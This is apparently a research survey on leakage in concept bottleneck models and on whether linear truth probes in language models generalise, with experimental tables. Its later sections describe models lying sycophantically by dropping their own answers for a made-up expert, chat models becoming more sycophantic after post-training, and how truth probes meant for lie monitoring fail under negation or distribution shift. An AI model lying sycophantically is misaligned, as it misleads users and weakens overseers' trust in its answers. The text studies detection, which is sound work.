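Passing only 0s and 1s to the final step reduces leakage less than we might hope. Ten yes-or-no concepts can sort inputs into as many as 1,024 groups, and the final step can learn which answer is common in each group, whatever the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images.

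Leakage also undermines the common practice of reading the final step's weights as evidence of which concepts go with which labels. If the final step puts a large weight on a unit called "increased tremors" when diagnosing Parkinson's disease, a doctor might conclude that tremors go with the disease in this group of patients. That doesn't follow, because in the digit experiment a unit was useful even though its concept was constant.

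### When a needed concept is missing

Training favors leakage more strongly when the listed concepts don't determine the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task around three independent random numbers, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The answer is "yes" if at least two of them are positive. The model receives seven complicated functions of the numbers as input, and its bottleneck has only two units, "x is positive" and "y is positive".

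If both of those concepts are positive, the answer is "yes", and if neither is, the answer is "no". If exactly one is positive, the answer depends on z, so a model given only the concepts' true values has to guess. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are in this group, so a quarter of the pairings between a "yes" case and a "no" case are ties. A tie counts as half a win, so the highest possible AUROC for such a model is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

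A network given the true values of the two concepts scored exactly 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck, which had units for the same two concepts, scored 0.999. The information about z must have passed through the units named after x and y. Each of those units predicted the sign of z with an AUROC of about 0.75. Because x, y and z are independent, a unit that encoded only its own concept would have had an AUROC of 0.5.

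Now suppose someone corrects both units in this model by entering their true values. Those values contain no information about z, so the correction makes the model worse by limiting its AUROC to at most 0.875.

Something similar seems to happen in larger models. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained a plain soft bottleneck to recognize 50 animal species from a random tenth of the 85 available concepts. When they corrected every concept on ordinary test photos, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.6%. When the concept set was incomplete, bottlenecks that pass logits, which have even more room for extra information, also became less accurate as more concepts were corrected.

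One possible remedy is to add an unlabelled unit to capture whatever the labelled concepts miss. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the toy task, but the units for x and y stayed impure. The extra unit predicted the sign of z with an AUROC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, which they interpreted as a failure to align with the missing concept. This may slightly understate what the unit learned. Such a wide spread suggests that the AUROC was near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others, and an unlabelled unit that ranks z backwards still carries full information about its sign. Even a model with labelled units for all three concepts had some leakage, with each unit predicting the other concepts at an AUROC above 0.6.

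Another remedy, used in concept whitening, is to force the units to be uncorrelated. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, even though u determines u². On a digit task, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any part of the whitened representation.

They also found that leakage can serve as a diagnostic. If soft concept values predict the answer much better than hard ones, the concept set is probably missing something or dividing the cases too coarsely, and an expert can look for better concepts.

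### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage precisely using *mutual information*. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the unit that stands for it, and Y the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the two forms of leakage that Parisini and colleagues, among others, distinguish:

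- *Concepts-task leakage*: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The unit contains more information about the answer than the concept does.
- *Interconcept leakage*: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The unit contains more information about another concept than its own concept does.

The comparison with the true concept is needed because real concepts often carry information about each other. For instance, most horse-like animals aren't striped, so even a perfectly pure "striped" unit would help predict whether an animal is horse-like.

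For example, suppose the "x is positive" unit in the toy task took four different values that revealed the signs of both x and z.

| Information about | True concept "x is positive" | Leaky unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits |
| "z is positive" | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Knowing the sign of x removes 0.19 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. This is because the answer is "yes" in three quarters of cases where x is positive, which leaves 0.81 bits. Knowing the signs of both x and z leaves 0.5 bits, because the answer is then certain half the time and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" otherwise. The concepts-task leakage is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, and the interconcept leakage is 1 bit, even though the unit always gives the correct sign of x.

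Parisini and colleagues built a score for each form of leakage. They found that the scores are more reliable than earlier measures and strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts. A developer can therefore check for leakage before anyone relies on corrections.

The scores have limits. Units are usually continuous and sometimes consist of many numbers, so the mutual information has to be estimated. A unit that often gets its own concept wrong also loses information about the answer, and this loss can cancel out the leaked information, so a difference of zero doesn't prove that the unit is free of leakage. Any estimate also applies only to the data it came from.

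### What concept units respond to in an image

Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image affect a unit by making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, they found that high concept accuracy doesn't mean that a unit relies only on features of its concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues (2025) examined whether units depend on the right region of the input and found that they may not. A "wing colour" unit that fails this test might change its output when someone edits only the bird's head.

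The standard bird dataset makes this failure easy to produce. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared and most later work uses, every photo of a species has the same concept labels. A network that recognizes a species by its beak can therefore infer the wing colour from the species, and the result will always match the training labels. This is close to perfect aliasing, in which two candidate concepts agree on every training example. The wing-colour unit would be wrong on a bird with an unusual combination of features, such as a young bird whose wings haven't yet reached their adult colour.

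Some newer bottlenecks get their concept labels from vision-language models, which relate images to text, instead of from people. This is much cheaper, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that their concept lists leave out useful information. They also compute their concepts from representations that contain far more information than the concepts themselves, so plenty of other information could leak.

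### Leakage poisoning

Many designers now allow leakage on purpose. They add a *side channel*, a route by which information can get from the input to the final step without passing through the named concepts. There are two common designs:

- A *hybrid* bottleneck adds a set of unlabelled units next to the concept units.
- A *concept embedding model*, or CEM, represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and computes both from the image. It mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability of the concept. A correction selects one of the lists outright.

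On ordinary data, side channels work well. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, with a random quarter of the bird concepts, a CEM classified 74.4% of photos correctly, compared with 56.5% for a plain bottleneck. They then tested the models on noisy photos, made by randomly changing up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. A person can still recognize the bird's features in these photos, so this should be an ideal case for corrections.

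What happens instead is what they call *leakage poisoning*:

1. During training, the final step learns to combine the concepts with the side channel.
2. A noisy image then produces wrong concept predictions and also side-channel values unlike any from training.
3. A person corrects all the concepts.
4. The side channel doesn't change, because the model still computes it from the noisy image.
5. The final step combines correct concepts with meaningless side-channel values, and often gives the wrong answer.

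The table gives the accuracy of several models on the bird task with a quarter of the concepts. IntCEM is a version of CEM whose training prepares it for corrections, and MixCEM is the remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose.

| Model | Clean photos, no corrections | Clean photos, all corrected | Noisy photos, no corrections | Noisy photos, all corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
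| Plain bottleneck | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| IntCEM | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

All the models fail on noisy photos without intervention. When someone overwrites every unit in the plain bottleneck, its accuracy is 79.6% on both clean and noisy photos, because the image can no longer affect the answer. The hybrid and the CEM were far more accurate than the plain bottleneck on clean photos, but they are far less accurate on noisy ones after intervention.

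Poisoning can occur even when the concept list is complete. The true values of all 85 animal concepts are enough to identify every species, but when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues supplied them to a CEM, its accuracy was 98.9% on clean photos and 44.8% on noisy ones. The plain bottleneck scored 99.5% on both. With the full set of bird concepts, noise lowered the CEM's accuracy by less than three points, so the severity varies a lot between tasks.

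Two-dimensional plots of the CEM's bottleneck support this explanation. Clean and noisy photos formed separate clusters, which stayed separate after the researchers corrected every concept. Such plots can distort distances, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

### A minimum standard for corrections

How accurate should a corrected model be on unfamiliar data? Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a condition called *bounded intervenability*. Let S be the set of concepts that a person has corrected, c_S their true values, and p_S(y | x) the probability that the corrected model gives to the right answer y. Then for every S and every test distribution, the model should satisfy

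E_test[ p_S(y | x) ] ≥ E_real[ P(y | c_S) ].

The right-hand side is the best performance possible using only the corrected concepts, without the image. If the model does worse than this, its user would be better off reasoning from the corrections alone.

To apply the condition, they approximated the ideal guesser with a network trained on concept values. On the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, this network reached 55.5% accuracy from 60% of the concept groups and 87.6% from all of them. On noisy photos, the CEM fell well short, with 29.7% and 44.6%, while MixCEM did better than the network, with 68.6% and 90.4%. A model can also fail this test without being poisoned. The plain bottleneck reached only 49.5% and 79.6%, probably because its final step had learned from soft predictions rather than true values.

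The phrase "every test distribution" is too strong if taken literally. The left side is an average over new data, while the right side is an average over the original data. If the new data contained only species that look alike, or species whose relation to the concepts had changed, no model would be guaranteed to meet the standard. The standard makes sense for shifts such as noise and blur, which change the images but not what the concepts imply about the answer.

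### Damping the side channel

MixCEM is designed to keep the side channel on for familiar inputs and shut it off for unfamiliar ones. It relies on the observation that the model's concept predictions were much less certain on the noisy photos.

For each concept, MixCEM learns a fixed list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. To each it adds a residual r(x), computed from the image, which is the side channel. The residual is scaled by the model's certainty about the concept:

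c(x) = c_fixed + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is its entropy, which ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when p is 0.5.

| Predicted probability | Entropy | Share of the residual kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |

Training helps the final step predict the answer without the residuals. One term in the loss measures the error on the answer when the model receives the true concepts and the fixed lists, but no residuals. Training also drops residuals at random. After training, a calibration step adjusts the concept probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty, which makes the scaling more reliable.

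The gains were largest on the animal task with a tenth of the concepts. With every concept corrected on noisy photos, MixCEM got 83.7% right, compared with 42.1% for IntCEM and 35.5% for CEM. MixCEM also beat the ideal guesser's 76.3%, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that it can still extract useful leaked information from noisy photos. On clean photos without corrections, MixCEM was at most about two percentage points less accurate than CEM.

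Other shifts gave similar results. On photos shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than CEM and IntCEM once all concepts were corrected. In another test, models trained to add handwritten digits had to add digits from photos of house numbers, and only some of the digits' identities were available as concepts. MixCEM's AUROC after all corrections was about 0.31 higher than CEM's but only 0.07 higher than IntCEM's.

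However, the method closes the side channel only if the model's concept predictions become uncertain. If an unfamiliar background makes the model assign 99% probability to black wings on a bird that doesn't have them, the formula lets through 92% of the residual, even though the residual may be misleading on such an image. Confident errors like this also make a change of meaning hard to notice.

In the TravelingBirds dataset, each species appears against a typical background during training, but this link disappears at test time, so the backgrounds become misleading. MixCEM still did better than IntCEM, by more than ten points when the concept set was incomplete and the researchers had corrected all the concepts. But with the full concept set and no corrections, several models did better than MixCEM, including the plain bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed representations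 of concepts leave less room for background information.

MixCEM also fell below the ideal guesser on two tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, the concept labels came from a vision-language model. With a fifth of the concepts corrected on noisy photos, MixCEM reached 48.8% accuracy, against 63.9% for the guesser. On a face-recognition task, where the labels were subjective human judgments, it fell below the guesser more briefly. The researchers blame noisy concept labels in both cases. They add that even an expert can't correct a concept that a shift has made unrecognizable, and that corrected models don't always regain their full accuracy on familiar data.

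### Can leakage be benign?

In the 2026 paper, the same first author, Espinosa Zarlenga, has since argued that the field should control leakage instead of eliminating it. The argument starts from the fact that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. A model that passes on only the listed concepts must then be inaccurate. People generally won't accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability, so the model also has to pass on information outside those concepts.

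On this view, leakage is benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that corrections change and a residual Rᵢ that they leave alone, and two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together, R, contain everything in the input X that helps to predict the answer and isn't already in the concepts.
- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. What the true concept adds to the prediction is in the part that a correction changes.

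In the toy task with x, y and z, the units for x and y would contain only the signs of x and y, and a separate residual would contain the sign of z. Correcting a unit would then remove its errors without destroying information about z.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, L_int, the error on the answer when the model receives the true value of every concept along with its usual residuals. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, minimizing this loss maximizes sufficiency. It only hypothesizes that the loss also encourages localization, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

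The main test used 22 bird concepts and compared an independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, with a hybrid that had 500 unlabelled units and a strong weight on L_int.

| Measure | Low-leakage bottleneck | Hybrid with L_int |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUROC for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Averaged over different numbers of corrected concepts, the hybrid was also more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five most heavily weighted units for each species in both models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as for two low-leakage bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without L_int, only 2.01 were the same. The conclusion is that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the low-leakage one, so it is unclear in what sense the leaky model would be less interpretable.

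This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but weaker evidence about what the units mean. The toy task showed that a unit can be accurate and still contain a second concept, so two units with similar concept scores may carry different information. Similar weights show which units matter to the final step, but not what those units contain.

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that sufficiency and localization don't guarantee that corrections help. Correcting a concept can increase the squared error by an arbitrarily large amount even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like.

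In a simpler example, having black wings fully determines the answer, and the "black wings" unit is wrong on 5% of photos, spread evenly over black and other wings. The residual contains a flag that is 1 exactly when the unit is wrong, and the final step reverses the unit's value whenever the flag is 1, so the model is always right. If someone corrects the unit on those photos, the flag remains at 1, so the final step reverses the correct value and the model gets all of them wrong. Both conditions hold exactly here, because the residual adds nothing to the true concept, and the unit and flag together determine the answer.

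The theorem contradicts the original defence less than it seems to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because whether a correction helps also depends on how the final step uses those representations. Training with L_int would also penalize the model in the example, because its error rises when someone corrects the concept.

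The more damaging finding is that correcting only some of the concepts, as most users of a model with hundreds of them would, can increase the error. L_int covers only the case where every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting every concept reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

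That percentage counts any increase, however small, and most were small. The largest increase in loss along the way averaged 0.0054, compared with an increase of 0.0198 from correcting every concept in models trained without L_int. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what the task needed, which is exactly when, according to the defence, leakage is advisable.

Verghese and colleagues explain the harm as a kind of distribution shift caused by the corrections. Changing one concept without changing the related concepts and the residual can produce a combination that was absent from the final step's training data. For example, setting "striped" to 1 while "plain-coloured" is still at 0.9 describes an animal that cannot exist. Such combinations can arise even if the concept list is complete.

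Their remedy is a further loss term, which samples a set S of corrected concepts and one more concept i, and penalizes the model whenever the extra correction makes things worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, error with S and i corrected − error with S corrected).

Adding this to L_int reduced the worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The concept predictions had a mean squared error of 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.141 without either term but better than the 0.156 with L_int alone. So training a model to respond well to corrections can make its initial concept predictions slightly less accurate.

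None of this addresses leakage poisoning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections under distribution shift and may encourage shortcuts, but doesn't try to answer these concerns. Verghese and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic data and ordinary bird photos. The noise experiments suggest that using familiar data to prepare a model for corrections helps more in some cases than in others. IntCEM's training is similar in spirit to L_int, and on noisy bird photos it brought a fully corrected model from 44.6% to 78.0%. On noisy animal photos with a tenth of the concepts, it gained only seven points over CEM and remained below the plain bottleneck.

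Leakage that is benign on a developer's test data can be harmful on a user's data. Benign leakage is defined by sufficiency and localization, which are conditions on mutual information and therefore depend on the data distribution. For example, a residual that contains the missing information on clean photos may contain nothing useful on noisy ones, but the final step still gives it the same weight.

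## Do truth directions carry over to new kinds of statement?

Leakage arises in networks trained to contain named concepts, but language models are not trained to have a "truth" unit. A truth probe therefore relies on whatever in the activations correlates with truth. A probe fitted on sentences about cities should be called a truth probe only if it also works on sentences about medicine and arithmetic, and on sentences that contain "not".

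A language model can learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two apart helps the network predict what comes next. The network first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements along a direction. On this account, the network predicts better by tracking whether the surrounding text is reliable, which is closely related to, but different from, whether a single statement is true.

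### The first transfer tests

Marks and Tegmark wrote several sets of simple statements, each with its own template. One placed cities in countries, one translated Spanish words, and one compared two numbers. They fitted probes on one set and tested them on the others, using Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, which shared topic or wording can't explain.

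A truth probe might be tracking probability instead, since true sentences are often also likely ones. For the statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the largest model gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on sets where they diverge. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

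Marks and Tegmark's steering results are harder to interpret. They scored each direction on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 on the Spanish translations for making false statements pass as true, and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic direction from the same data classified about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Yet the mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text, which classified truth poorly, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this. It suggests that a direction can change which statements a model labels as true even if it is a poor classifier of truth.

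All their statements were also uncontroversial, so "true" and "commonly believed" agreed on every example, another case of perfect aliasing.

### Negated statements

The best-known objection to truth probes is that they can fail on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark saw the same problem in their 13-billion-parameter model. At one layer, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated their negations. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, although in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same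 direction.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a correlate of truth, such as "close association", is responsible. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that two directions are at work. One, t_G, separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated. The other, t_P, separates them for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The idea is then that

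h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is an average activation. True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, while negated ones differ along t_G − t_P. A mass-mean probe fitted on affirmative statements has weights proportional to t_G + t_P, so its separation of negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and reverses the ranking if t_P is longer. Its score on affirmative statements does not indicate which case holds. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the class means, and the weights point along t_G.

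This explains why transfer improved when Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data. The improvement came mostly from the probes now working on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, even to datasets that resemble neither, as we would expect if training on other kinds of opposites also cancels out features that correlate with truth.

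### The layer and the model both matter

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share then declined.

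Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative city statements using logistic regression rather than class means, and the probes still behaved as the formula predicts. By layer 8 they were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes fitted the same way worked on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

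Whether truth directions carry over also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negation |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
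| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models tend to do better, but even a probe that scores 0.51 passes. The paper also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some of the failures may come from the choice of layer. Tests with random weights rule out the possibility that probes create the truth direction themselves. Probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

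*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the negation failures to the models. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute them to the probes, because a new non-linear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as for the original statements. The two findings are compatible because a new probe can use t_G − t_P, which may separate negated statements perfectly while pointing in a different direction from t_G + t_P. The information is present in both kinds of statement, but a single old probe may not find it in both.

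### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Negation changes the wording of a claim. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also varied what makes a claim true. They assembled five sets:

| Type of truth | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
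| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a described action |

A language model wrote the first four sets, each with about 1,200 statements. It produced the false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting "not". The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing collection.

Two further sets contain lies. For *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions to establish what it believed, then asked again after a made-up expert had endorsed a particular answer. A case counts as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the expert's. Each lie is paired with an honest case that has the same question and biography, but in which the expert endorses the model's original answer.

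In *expectation-inverted lying*, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement then counts as honest because it is what the user asked for, and a true statement counts as a lie.

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with logistic-regression probes at layer 33. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the others. For example, the probe for definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types. A measure of similarity between probes that accounts for the spread of the test data predicted nearly all of this variation.

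The expectation-inverted labels are the reverse of factual truth, so a probe that learned them by detecting falsehood would have an AUROC of 0 on ordinary statements. An AUROC of 0.28 means that the probe, with its outputs reversed, is a mediocre truth probe with an AUROC of 0.72.

The 0.55 is more informative. On these labels, factual probes would have scored near 0 under the "dishonest person" prompt if they had kept tracking factual truth, and near 1 if they had tracked what the user expected. A score of 0.55 means they tracked neither. Scored against factual truth instead, 0.55 becomes 0.45, so the probes could no longer rank true statements above false ones.

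In the sycophancy pairs, the model agrees with the expert in both the lie and its honest partner, so whether the model's answer is wrong by its own assessment always matches whether the expert's answer is. A probe fitted on these pairs could follow either. Its high score on sycophancy data therefore doesn't show that the model represents itself as lying, and its weak transfer (0.60 to definitional truth) may mean that it follows something other than the truth of a statement. The expert's confidence may also have sometimes changed the model's assessment, in which case the answer wasn't a lie.

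### What joint training can show

When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the best single probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that fitting on one domain fails to recover it. The earlier formula shows how this can happen if each domain's examples differ both in a shared truth component and in components peculiar to that domain. A probe fitted on one domain can mix the two, but a probe fitted on all of them does badly in some domains unless it relies on components that work in every domain.

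But joint training can succeed even when there is no shared component. For example, suppose two domains have activations that consist of two numbers, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In one domain, false statements are centred on (−2, 0) and true ones on (2, 0). In the other, false statements are centred on (0, −2) and true ones on (0, 2).

| Weights | AUROC in the first domain | AUROC in the second domain |
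| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), fitted on the first | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), fitted on the second | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| (1, 1), fitted on both | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The joint probe works well in both domains although their truth directions are perpendicular. A joint probe can work even when the directions are partly opposed. For example, if true statements are separated from false ones along (1, 0) in one domain and (−1, 2) in another, weights of (1, 1) rank true statements above false ones in both. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so many such compromises are possible. The joint result therefore shows that one set of weights can work in every domain in the probe's training data, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model has a single representation of truth.

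### Erasing and steering along truth directions

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction from the activations. They began with all the domains together and extracted five mutually perpendicular directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark about concealing insider trading, and the later ones also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and fitted probes on single domains using what was left. These single-domain probes were accurate in their own domain but near chance in others.

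A second experiment erased everything that a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then refitted probes for the others. Each new probe was still perfect on the type it was trained on, but it transferred well to some domains and not at all to others. Where transfer failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. Ying and colleagues infer that truth directions form a spectrum, with some working in every domain, some in several, and some in only one.

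The experiments are good evidence against a single truth direction, since several perpendicular directions each work across domains. They are weaker evidence that each domain has its own kind of *truth*. A language model generated most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced spurious features. If false fictional statements share a quirk of phrasing, a "fiction-only truth direction" could be detecting that quirk, and it would still work on held-out statements because they would share the quirk too.

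In a separate test, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding directions to its activations as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general directions lowered it by 0.07. This means that domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and the general directions lowered them by about 7%. The effects were larger when the model already favoured the correct answer, and came from making the wrong answer less likely.

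So the general directions are good for detection but don't help the model answer truthfully. Ying and colleagues suggest that these may be sums of specific directions, and that the model uses only the specific ones, as in the toy example above. However, the test used only factual recall, which favours directions from factual domains, and the changes were too small to flip answers reliably.

### How post-training moves sycophancy away

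A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models by fitting probes on the truth types other than ethics and testing them on sycophantic lying.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.74 | 0.59 |

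(These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, so the 0.62 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.55.)

The directions of the probes also moved apart. A factual probe detected sycophancy poorly even in the base models, and post-training made it worse. In two Qwen models from Alibaba, the same change appeared only with the stronger penalty. Ying and colleagues propose that the separation might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

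### Typos, word order and translation

The shifts so far involve different claims or situations. Haller and colleagues kept the claims and changed their form. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They fitted a new probe on each altered version, so their experiment measures whether true and false statements remain separable. It doesn't test whether a probe fitted on the original statements still works, and such a probe would usually do worse than a new one.

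On simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell steadily as the text became more surprising to the model. Translation hardly made the text more surprising, but it reduced AUROC more sharply than that trend predicts. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so it wasn't confined to facts the model didn't know.

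Haller and colleagues report slopes more often than end scores, so the size of the decline is hard to compare with other studies. Among the Llama models, the decline with a non-linear probe was steepest at 70 billion parameters, whereas *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and Marks and Tegmark both found better transfer in larger models. Larger models may have a more general truth direction for clean text but still separate true from false statements less well when the text is damaged.

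### Changed definitions of "true"

A probe also depends on which statements its makers label true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined statements that are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Some were about fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others about invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled one of these groups as true and refitted the probe on the same activations. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, across sixteen models.

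| Newly labelled as true | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements with invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations (control) | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

For word definitions, most of the statements whose verdicts changed were true ones that the new probe rejected. Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. In their account, fictional places appear in the models' training data and are represented as a distinct group, while invented names are unfamiliar and are represented close to real facts.

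Their distance measurements support the second half of that explanation. In the word-definition data, invented statements lay close to both true and false ones, so a flat boundary could hardly group them with the true statements without including false ones too. The many changed verdicts partly reflect the difficulty of this task, not only a weak representation of truth. Redefining fiction as true, in contrast, had about the same effect as the random control or less.

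### Harder tasks and different prompts

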